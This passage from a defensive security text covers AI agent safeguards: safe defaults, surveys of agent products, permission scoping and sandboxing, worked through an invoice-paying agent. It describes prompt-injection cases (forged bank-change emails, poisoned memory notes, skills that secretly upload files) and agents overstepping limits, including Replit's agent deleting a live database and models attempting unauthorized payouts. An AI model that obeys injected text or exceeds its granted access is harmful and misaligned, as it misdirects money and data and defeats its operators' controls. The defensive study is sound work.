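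The Lax default therefore reduced request forgery without eliminating it. `TrustedSqlString` comes close to eliminating SQL injection in code that uses it. It covers every command that passes through the interface, and it is harder to bypass than Django's request forgery protection. A Django developer can exempt a page by adding one line, but a Google developer needs a security expert's agreement to call the raw database function.

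### A payment as a risky operation

In an agent framework, the model takes the place of the programmer who calls the library. For the invoice agent, a tool call such as `pay(account, amount)` is a risky operation with at least these preconditions:

- **Approved payee:** the account belongs to a supplier in the vendor database, which the agent cannot edit.
- **Amount within limits:** the amount is above zero and below a maximum for one payment, and it keeps the day's total below a second maximum.
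- **Trusted details:** no text from an email or invoice has determined who receives the money or how much.

The framework can check the payee and the amount just before it pays. With a limit of €10,000, the check would stop an agent that misread an invoice for €1,250.00 as €125,000, but not one that misread €80.00 as €8,000.

Whether payment details can be trusted depends on where they came from, as with an SQL command, but a model makes their origin harder to trace. If it reads a database record and a forged invoice together, then writes out an account number as new text, the framework cannot determine from that text which source the number came from. One remedy is to stop accepting account numbers from the model. If the tool is `pay(supplier, amount)` and ordinary code looks up the account, an attacker's email may still influence which supplier gets paid, but it cannot introduce a new account.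 Languages designed for agents go further and attach a record of origin to each value.

The amount is harder to secure because it normally comes from the invoice, which an outsider wrote. Applying the rule about trusted details strictly would block every payment. A database can safely accept an outsider's text as a bound parameter because injection requires the text to become part of the command, but a false amount does harm even as an ordinary value. The company therefore needs a second source for the amount, such as its own purchase order or an employee who confirms it.

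The list is also incomplete. An agent that mistakes a payment reminder for a new invoice could meet all three conditions and pay the same bill twice, so someone has to think of adding "not already paid". Finifter and Wagner saw the same difficulty in web applications. They knew of no framework that automatically prevented users from bypassing authorization, because that requires a correct policy about who may do what. Framework designers cannot write a company's payment policy in advance, but they could prevent `pay` from running until the developer has supplied one.

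They would also have to forbid direct use of the risky operation, as in Safe Coding's fifth step. If the invoice agent can run scripts on a machine that stores the bank login, a script could contact the bank directly and skip every check inside `pay`. Like the original `db.Query`, the script tool accepts any text, but it is much harder to state a precondition that separates harmless scripts from harmful ones.

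Safe Coding's assumption that developers mean well also fails once a model is following an attacker's instructions. Google does not expect its own developers to rebuild a forbidden string from permitted characters, but an attacker could tell the model to do it. The checks on a payment therefore have to run in code that the model cannot rewrite or bypass.

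## What agent frameworks allow by default, and how they have failed

Checks like those on the invoice agent's payments help only if they are switched on. Most agent products now offer some way to restrict what the model can do, but fewer apply strict limits by default. In 2026, one of the best-known products changed its default from approval by a person to approval by a second model.

### What 21 products offer

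In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, including coding agents such as Codex, libraries such as LangChain and company platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. They worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they may have missed protections that companies do not disclose. They also counted how many research papers proposed each kind of protection.

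| Protection | Products that have it (of 21) | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings: limits on tools, files or networks | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval: a person allows or refuses an action | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data | 0 | 8 |
| Automated checks that an action fits the user's request | 0 | 5 |

A product counts if it has at least one such mechanism, even if it is off by default. Written policies also vary in strength. Five of the policy mechanisms are text that the model is supposed to follow, such as the CLAUDE.md file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write standing instructions. An injected instruction can contradict that text. Google's Gemini CLI instead uses ordinary code to check actions against a rule file.

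The survey's figure of zero for automated intent checks was already doubtful in April, because Anthropic had released a preview of "auto mode" for Claude Code in March. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes its documentation, which describes a separate model that reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action "matches what you asked for". That fits the survey's definition of an intent check, though the survey may have left it out because it was still a preview.

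### What happens if nobody changes a setting

The survey also sorts products by their default stance.

| Default stance | Without any configuration | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent may do anything | Aider, Copilot CLI in "YOLO" mode, Cursor in Auto-Run mode |
| Partial | Common actions go ahead and riskier ones wait for approval | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | The agent may do nothing until someone permits it | Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI |
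| Tiered | Different layers have different defaults | OpenClaw, Amazon Bedrock |

Of the survey's three examples of open defaults, only Aider, a coding agent without a sandbox, is open by default. The other two, YOLO mode and Auto-Run, are escape hatches that users have to turn on, and elsewhere the survey lists one of those two products as closed and the other as partial.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off, and the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. The label for Codex therefore still fits, except that Codex can normally edit files inside that folder without asking. If the invoice agent ran this way, a script could not copy stored passwords to an outside server, but it could still delete the folder of invoices it was working on.

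Claude Code's default has changed since the survey. Under the old default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a person had to approve every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most paid plans would switch to automated review, which lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in this mode by default. Users who want to approve most edits, commands and network requests themselves can select what Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now calls Manual mode.

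Auto mode does not fit any of the survey's four stances. The agent can do much without a person's approval, but a second model can stop it. Anthropic reports that automated review caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests, and that users accept 93% of manual prompts. The drawback is that the reviewing model reads a conversation that may contain an attacker's text. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary but does not change the boundary.

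OpenClaw's "tiered" label is misleading. The survey bases it on a design in which the agent layer denies actions by default but tools inside the sandbox are allowed. However, OpenClaw's May 2026 security guidance stated that commands run on the user's computer without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings, and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September, confirms that sandboxing is off by default. An invoice agent installed with these defaults could run any script with the clerk's full privileges.

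Other OpenClaw defaults are strict. Its central program accepts connections only from the same computer unless the user has set up authentication, and its standard container sandbox, once switched on, has no network access. These settings keep strangers from connecting to the agent but do little to limit what the agent itself can do. OpenClaw justifies this by assuming a single trusted operator, but the agent also reads emails and web pages from people this assumption doesn't cover. The project advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, and it publishes a configuration that blocks command execution, but users who follow this advice first have to reverse the default.

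Even a strict default may not last, because most of the surveyed products let users widen the agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them again. Each click on "always allow" moves the product further from its default settings.

### Libraries leave protection to developers

Developer libraries offer even less protection by default. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, examined LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using documentation, source code and published security studies. They looked for six protections:

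- a policy check between the model's plan and its execution
- limits on which tools a session may use, with what arguments and for how long
- validation of anything written to long-term memory
- security checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next
- authenticated messages between agents
- monitoring that detects unusual behaviour and contains it

Two people scored each of the 18 combinations of framework and protection. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

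| Framework | On by default | Needs configuration | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The column of zeros partly reflects a strict standard. The one protection missing from OpenAI's library is memory validation, but the library has no built-in long-term memory to validate. A developer using LangChain must also supply the tools the model can call, which is a kind of closed default, although the audit counts it as configuration. The scores record whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works. Still, 10 of the 18 protections exist but are off, so developers must know about them and enable them.

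Hossain and colleagues built a LangChain agent that decides invented claims for welfare benefits. They added one false policy note to its memory, with an instruction to refuse low-income applicants from one region. In three runs of 40 claims with a small model, the agent wrongly refused every eligible applicant the note targeted, and its average accuracy fell from 91% to 56%. Two larger commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, made the same error just as consistently on the targeted claims. A filter on memory writes stopped the attack and raised the small model's accuracy to 97%.

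In a separate test, all 100 attempts to make the agent use a tool improperly succeeded. After the researchers added a check that allowed only listed tools and locations, none succeeded. The check took about 0.13 milliseconds per call, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it off.

The tool check is likely to hold up better than the memory filter because it permits a short list of actions and refuses everything else. The filter relies mainly on patterns of suspicious text, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by rewording the note. They had also designed the filter with this sort of attack in mind. With the filter on, about a sixth of the targeted decisions were still wrong when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with a more complicated benefits policy.

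Frameworks can also detect a problem without acting on it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined version 0.2.38 of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents. It reports that one agent can criticise another's plan, but the warning does not stop the action unless the developer writes extra code.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the best overview of finished products. They collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents from public sources up to the end of 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They did not test the agents.

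| Protection documented | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limited permissions for tools | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |

The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Seven of the 13 agents for business workflows came with options for building guardrails but no documented sandbox. An undocumented sandbox may still exist, so these figures are a better guide to what customers can find out than to what the agents do. Not all products left safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, although users can let automatically triggered agents run without it.

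### Flaws in the framework's own code

Strict settings do not help if the code that enforces them is faulty. Zhang and colleagues collected the 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Of the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

All 446 involved code in JavaScript or TypeScript, which are memory-safe languages. The most common types were errors in permissions, files and commands.

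| Type of flaw | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | Someone gets around a permission check |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file path leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Outside text becomes part of a system command |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | The program fetches an address it should not |
| Missing authorization | 18 | The program never checks permission |
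| Incomplete denylist | 16 | A list of forbidden items leaves one out |
| Symlink following | 15 | A link redirects a file operation elsewhere |
| Missing authentication | 10 | The program never checks who is asking |

In one of these cases, OpenClaw inserted a folder's name into the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could name the folder could influence the agent. In another, it wrote a Telegram web address into an error message, which could expose sensitive data. A sandbox could limit what the agent did after reading a malicious folder name, but it would not have kept the address out of the error message.

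The types of flaw give a rough idea of how much might be gained from better defaults inside the code. Missing authorization, missing authentication and incomplete denylists together account for 44 advisories, about 10%. These are largely errors of omission, the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults address.

Path traversal, command injection, request forgery and symlink following account for another 96, or about 22%. To prevent these, developers could use safe abstractions similar to Google's database interface. For example, a file function could accept only paths already confirmed to be inside the permitted folder. Neither remedy would catch every flaw of these types. The largest group, authorization bypass, is harder to address because a check often exists but does the wrong thing.

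The total of 602 does not show that OpenClaw is less secure than other agents. The project is popular and attracts many researchers, and the audit does not include a line count from which to calculate vulnerability density. Advisory counts also cannot measure the damage done by open defaults, because OpenClaw usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a defined boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval rule. If an injected email leads the agent to run a damaging command that the default settings permit, there may be no advisory.

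Zhang and colleagues also tried to find such flaws automatically by writing search rules for two existing code scanners. They based the rules on advisories from before April and tested them on 217 later advisories. One scanner's detection rate rose from 22% to 67%, and the other's from 14% to 75%. These rates are generous, because flagging anything in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection.

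The scanners raised thousands of warnings on OpenClaw's code from June. The researchers checked 50 and found that six matched the flaw described by the scanner's rule. Two of the six were unsafe defaults: a sandbox mode that was off unless someone set it, and an authorization function that allowed access by default. The sandbox default looks like the one OpenClaw's developers defend as intentional, so they and the researchers may disagree about what counts as a flaw.

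### An agent with access to the live database

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. In their account, no attacker was involved.

A default that kept development agents away from production data would have prevented this deletion, whatever led the model to attempt it. A company that hosts both the test and live databases, and knows which is which, can provide this default most easily. A general-purpose library may have only an address and a password for each database, so the developer would need to label which one is live.

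Wang and colleagues go further and call open defaults "the source of every public incident in our corpus". They do not say how many incidents there were and describe only Replit's, though they mention that Aider also had some. They variously attribute the Replit incident to the overly broad configuration, to permissions that accumulated over time, and to a default that was open from the start. If the permissions accumulated, a stricter default might only have delayed the deletion.

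Supporting the claim also requires comparing the incidents with how much people use each setting. Suppose open defaults are no more dangerous than closed ones, but 80% of all agent use happens under open defaults. Each incident would then have an 80% chance of involving an open default. The probability that *n* independent incidents all involved one would be 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 14. The survey gives no usage figures, so even a longer list of incidents would be hard to interpret.

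Incidents outside the survey's collection do not fit the pattern neatly either. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents, including Claude Code, whose default the survey classed as partial. That category is broad and may include weaknesses that researchers demonstrated but that harmed no one. The Replit deletion is good evidence that excessive authority can turn an error into a serious loss, but it does not show how much more often this happens under open defaults.

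### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model could also do something plainly harmful without an outsider planting instructions. Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a practice server as a cybersecurity exercise. The server runs software from a public project, and the agent submits malicious code to that project to get in, even though nobody asked it to attack outsiders and nothing it read suggested doing so.

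The agent could not reach the project with the network closed, which is the default in Codex. But many tasks need a connection, and the default no longer protects once someone opens the network. A framework could limit access by asking for a list of permitted sites instead of offering a single switch for the whole internet. For this exercise, the list could contain only the practice server.

Such a list would not stop harm done through a site or tool that the agent needs. A coding agent with permission to submit changes to a project can submit malicious ones. An invoice agent that is allowed to email suppliers can send one of them a false accusation of fraud.

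## Permission scoping

A permission scope defines which actions an agent may take, which resources it may use, and for how long. To prevent an agent from misusing a site or tool it needs for its work, permissions must depend on what each tool call would do. If the framework enforces the scope in ordinary code, it blocks forbidden calls regardless of what the model has read.

### The confused deputy

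Suppose someone emails the invoice agent to say that Acme, a supplier, has changed banks and wants its payments sent to a new account. The sender has no access to the company's bank, but the agent does, through a clerk's login. If the agent pays the new account, the bank receives a valid login and a well-formed request, so it has no reason to refuse. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

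Checking who made the request does not help, because the agent does work for the company. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes which tools an agent has from whether it may make a particular call with particular values. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library for taking payments. By default, all three limit the agent to certain tools or actions, but none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A framework may check that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but both Acme's account number and an attacker's would pass that check.

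To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a ready-made tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran it against a mock payment service. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

The demonstration shows how a framework handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one. In companion tests of 27 models, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average and flagship models in 19%, although some flagship models also did badly. Leaving the decision to the model is therefore probably riskiest where companies use cheap models for large volumes of work.

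### A policy for the invoice agent

A default-closed policy for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
allow read_email(), extract_amounts(invoice), look_up(supplier)

allow pay(supplier, account, amount, invoice) only if
    account == vendor_db[supplier].account
    and 0 < amount <= 10000
    and paid_today + amount <= 40000
    and invoice not in paid_invoices

allow send_reply(address, text) only if
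    address in vendor_db.email_addresses

refuse everything else,
    including any call whose conditions cannot be evaluated
```

Only employees can edit the policy and the vendor database, `vendor_db`. The policy has no rule allowing the agent to edit the database or run arbitrary scripts, so the framework blocks both. The agent reads invoice amounts with `extract_amounts`, a fixed program that replaces the general script tool.

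Three calls show how the policy works:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| `pay("Acme", "DE-1111", 1250, "A-207")` | The account matches the database, the amount is within both limits and nobody has paid invoice A-207, so the payment goes ahead |
| `pay("Acme", "XX-9999", 1250, "A-207")` | The account differs from the one on file, so the framework refuses |
| `send_reply("anna@acme-billing.example", "...")` | The address is not in the database, so the framework refuses |

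The second refusal is right even if Acme has changed banks, because an employee should confirm the change with Acme before updating the database. The third may be a mistake, because Anna could be either an impostor or Acme's new accountant, and the framework cannot distinguish between the two.

After a refusal, the framework can stop the agent, ask a person or return an error to the model. Returning an error lets the agent carry on with the other invoices. It also lets a misled agent try another route, so every tool that can move money needs the same check.

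The policy still permits some harm. Suppose someone takes over Acme's mailbox and sends an email with a hidden request for the prices of a competitor, Bolt. The policy allows the call `send_reply("orders@acme.example", "Bolt charges €4.10 a unit")` because it checks only that the recipient's address is on file, not what the reply contains.

The wording of a condition can matter too. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN, the value programs use for "not a number". Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above a limit lets it through, while a rule that allows only amounts within a range blocks it. The second rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for basing access on permission.

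After the repair, ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a test suite. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show that false refusals are rare. A checker that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

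### How precise a permission can be

The invoice policy mostly restricts tool arguments. Permissions can also cover whole tools or particular resources, and any permission can expire when a task ends.

| Permission | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | The agent may use `pay` | Any payment to anyone |
| Arguments | The agent may use `pay` only for accounts on file | The same harm through another tool that lacks the rule |
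| Resource | The agent may read Acme's record, through any tool | Any use of what it reads there |
| One task | The agent may read Acme's record only while answering Acme | Misuse during the task |

The last kind would make Bolt's prices harder to leak, because the agent could not look up Bolt while answering Acme. It would not help if Bolt's prices were already in the prompt from an earlier email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a framework should limit how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent can pass to a sub-agent.

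### Rules that change during a task

The invoice agent does the same job every day, so the company can write its policy once. Policies for general assistants are harder to write. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of agent products that users cannot list every permission in advance because new sub-goals emerge while the agent works.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate instructions and the attack both arrive as text in an email.

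Progent, their system, handles this in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, for example searching only for emails from Alice.
2. Ordinary code checks every call. It applies the rules that forbid before the rules that allow, and refuses a call that matches neither. By default the agent receives the reason and a reminder of the user's task.
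3. When a tool returns new information, the language model can propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In Progent, a policy update that allows any new call needs approval, even if it removes many others. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without approval. Adding permission to send email would need approval, even if a malicious message had fooled the model that writes the policy.

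*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) showed that malicious text in a tool's output could lead an earlier version of the system to loosen its own rules, a weakness the solver addresses. Mellafe Zuvic is stricter, holding that no part of a policy should come from a model, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule governing that call. This is practical for a fixed job, but a person would have to write new rules for every task given to a general assistant.

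Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

These results do not depend on the solver. The researchers approved every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user, so the reduction came from the rules the language model wrote. The first policy, without updates, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and human review of the policies cut them to zero. Only 6% of updates included a request for new permissions.

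Progent adds less to a model that already resists attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, successful attacks fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

In the same tests, a rival defence removed every tool that a task did not seem to need but did not limit the arguments passed to the remaining tools. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow any use of it.

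### Permissions on resources

A rule on a tool's arguments applies only to that tool, so a company with two email tools must write its rule on email addresses twice. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. For example, a user can grant read access to the calendar for June 2026, and the permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's API or opens its web page.

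In AC4A, each application supplies a function that translates a call into the permissions it needs. AC4A runs the call only if the user has granted all of them. For example, an agent with only read access to June in a calendar cannot view July or add an event in June. On a web page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see.

Users choose what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around it, or have a language model draft the permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, the system grants the missing permission itself, which Sharma and Grossman say provides no security beyond a log.

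The AC4A paper demonstrates the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking but does not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it disrupts. AC4A also could not fully express the invoice policy, because it has no simple way to allow only payments below a set amount. Its web protection depends on someone listing the sensitive parts of each page. Anything not listed stays visible, so the protection is open by default.

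### Permissions that services already define

Many online services already group their functions into scopes, each of which permits certain operations, such as reading messages. Under OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their account, the app receives a token with one or more scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to find the least access that an agent's plan requires.

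Let x(s) be 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it does not. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(s) · x(s)

subject to the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one chosen scope permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scope once, for the session or permanently. The calculation is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

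This measure counts deleting a calendar the same as reading one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes another problem. Two permissions can each be just enough for a task without either containing the other. Suppose one permission allows reading and labelling emails, and another allows reading and forwarding them. Either is enough for a task that only involves reading, so someone has to decide whether labelling or forwarding is less dangerous.

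Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions that required 32 operations, but its scopes permitted 50, including deleting emails. MiniScope, which added only 1–6% to running time, could have caught this. The researchers did not test MiniScope against attacks. It also does not stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

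### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. The current rules, in MCP's *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional and cover servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates directly with the agent program should instead take credentials, such as a stored password, from its environment, so it has whatever access those credentials give.

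For a web server that uses authorization, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The agent's program sends a request without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes it needs.
2. The program asks the user to authorize those scopes. If the server named none, the program requests every scope on the server's published list, which should contain only the minimum for basic use.
3. If a later call needs more access, the server refuses again and names the scopes for that call. The program then requests a new token that combines them with the scopes it requested before.

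The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens issued for other servers and forbids it from passing a token it receives to another service. It uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for cases where an attacker obtains a token through an intermediary server without the user's consent. These rules do not address an email that leads an agent to misuse a valid token.

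*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the latest revision as a set of refinements with no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Server developers still decide how finely to divide their servers' scopes and whether to check the recipient of a payment.

Permissions can also accumulate. Tokens may expire, but nothing in the third step removes a scope once the agent has finished with it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call correctly from limiting a permission over its whole lifetime. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge the same problem in AC4A, where an agent with permission to change one appointment could later use that permission to delete another on the same day.

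### Permissions that a skill declares

Users can also give agents new abilities by downloading skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires each skill to come with a manifest listing the types of action it needs, much as Android apps declare their permissions. When a skill runs a shell command, SkillGuard first uses a language model to infer what the command and its scripts would do, then checks the result against the manifest.

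The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, an existing benchmark that pairs clean skills with versions containing an obvious or a disguised attack. In one disguised attack, a skill for editing Word files told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the document to an attacker. SkillGuard blocked the upload because the manifest did not include sending data to the web. Across three coding agents, the attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones.

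The benchmarks differ, but SkillGuard's smaller reduction fits its coarser permissions. One successful attack made an email skill forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. That requires the same permissions as sending an ordinary email, and the manifest did not restrict the recipient.

The researchers approved every permission that a manifest declared. This made the test stricter, since a real user might have refused some. But they wrote the manifests from clean copies of the skills, which made the test more lenient because a malicious author could declare everything an attack required.

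### Who writes the rules, and what mistakes cost

When companies don't know what access an agent will need, they often grant too much. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, business agents typically receive fixed credentials for every tool their role might need. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes CapScope, a system that predicts what access each coding task will require and sets an upper limit before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text in those files then cannot raise the limit, but if the prediction is too low, the agent could be unable to finish the task.

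Language models can write rules for agents, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues report that automatic rule generation for AgentSpec, a language for restricting agents, had a recall of 70.96%, meaning it missed about 29% of the rules it should have produced. In a system that denies actions by default, the model would write permissions instead, and similar omissions would block legitimate work rather than permit harm.

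A model can also grant an agent too much access. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the smallest sufficient set of scopes, commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' errors granted more access than the agent needed. Newer models may do better, but since the scopes and plan are known, a solver can find the smallest set exactly.

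Rules that are too tight cause tasks to fail. With SkillGuard, the three coding agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks, down from 108 without it. The whole net loss came from Codex, which went from completing 40 of its 41 tasks to 32. Pan and colleagues suggest that the manifests left out some actions the tasks required. Codex also tended to make a new plan after each refusal, and its average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds.

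*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, because few people would keep a protection that made an agent fail at a fifth of its work. Default-closed permissions are easiest to justify for an agent with a fixed job, such as paying invoices, because a company can correct its list of permissions once and keep using it. A general assistant needs new permissions much more often, and the person deciding on each request may not know whether the task or an attacker prompted it.

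## Sandboxing tool calls

A framework can check the values in `pay(supplier, amount)`, but it cannot determine what `python extract.py` will do from the command alone, because that depends on the script's contents. A company can ban scripts, as the invoice policy does, but coding agents and many office agents need them. A sandbox limits which files, networks and processes a tool call can reach, whatever the command does. Like a permission scope, it works regardless of what the model has read.

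### One command from start to finish

Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice in an unusual format and writes a script, `extract.py`, to read the amount. If the agent ran in Claude Code with the sandbox switched on, Anthropic's documentation implies the following steps:

1. **Process start.** Claude Code has the operating system start the script inside the sandbox. Any program that the script launches inherits the same limits.
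2. **Files.** The script can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost everything on the computer, including stored passwords, unless the user has blocked those files. Some files in the project folder stay read-only, such as Claude Code's own settings, because a script that changed them could give itself more access.
3. **System calls.** Programs use system calls to request files, connections and other services from the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can refuse some of these calls. Claude Code offers it as an optional extra that stops the script from contacting other programs on the computer through local channels called Unix sockets.
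4. **Network.** The script has no direct connection to the internet. It can only go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of permitted sites. The list starts empty, and a new site normally needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the reviewing model.
5. **Credentials.** The user can choose to hide a password or access token behind a placeholder. The script sees only the placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved sites.
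6. **Result.** Claude Code returns the script's output to the model. If the proxy blocked a connection, the output names the site. The model may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox.

Under these standard settings, a script written on an attacker's orders could read stored passwords but not send them to an outside server, because that server is not on the list. As in Codex, the agent could still delete the invoice folder.

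The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent without network limits could send out private files, while an agent without file limits could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Some of the sandbox's defaults let commands run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. A user's rule that lets a command run without a prompt also lets the model rerun that command outside the sandbox. Users can change both defaults in the settings.

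The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it, so it would have no effect on `pay` or `send_reply` if a local MCP server provided them. To isolate everything within one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, virtual machine or similar wrapper.

### Why the operating system has to enforce the limits

OpenAI learned how easily programs can get around weaker limits when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that changed the settings ordinary network tools read, so that their traffic went to a dead address. This stopped most traffic from tools such as Git, but a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, as even non-malicious programs sometimes do.

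The Windows firewall could block connections properly, but it could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. Codex therefore creates two extra Windows accounts, blocks one of them from the network, and chooses between them based on whether a command should have network access. Someone with administrator rights must approve this setup, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

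Wiesen also explains why the isolation tools that come with Windows were unsuitable. AppContainer is for programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may use almost any tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the user's files and tools, and Windows Home does not include it.

### Isolation technologies compared

Agent frameworks can choose among several kinds of isolation. Stronger isolation is usually slower or makes it harder to work with the user's own files.

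| Technology | What it isolates | What it shares with the host computer | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap or Landlock on Linux) | A command and the programs it starts | The kernel, installed tools and usually most readable files | Very little delay, but some tools fail |
| Container, such as Docker | Programs with their own files, process list and network | The kernel | A short start-up and low overhead, but someone must package the tools |
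| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A container whose system calls mostly go to gVisor | The real kernel, with limited access | Slow when opening many files, and Linux only |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | A complete system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that divides it up | A system to boot, and files to bring in |
| WebAssembly | One program in a portable format | Only the functions that the host program offers it | Usually a quick start, but most existing programs need recompiling |

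Of the two Linux sandboxes, Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, while Landlock lets a process give up some of its access to the existing file system. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Codex combined Landlock with seccomp. OpenAI's documentation now lists Bubblewrap with seccomp.

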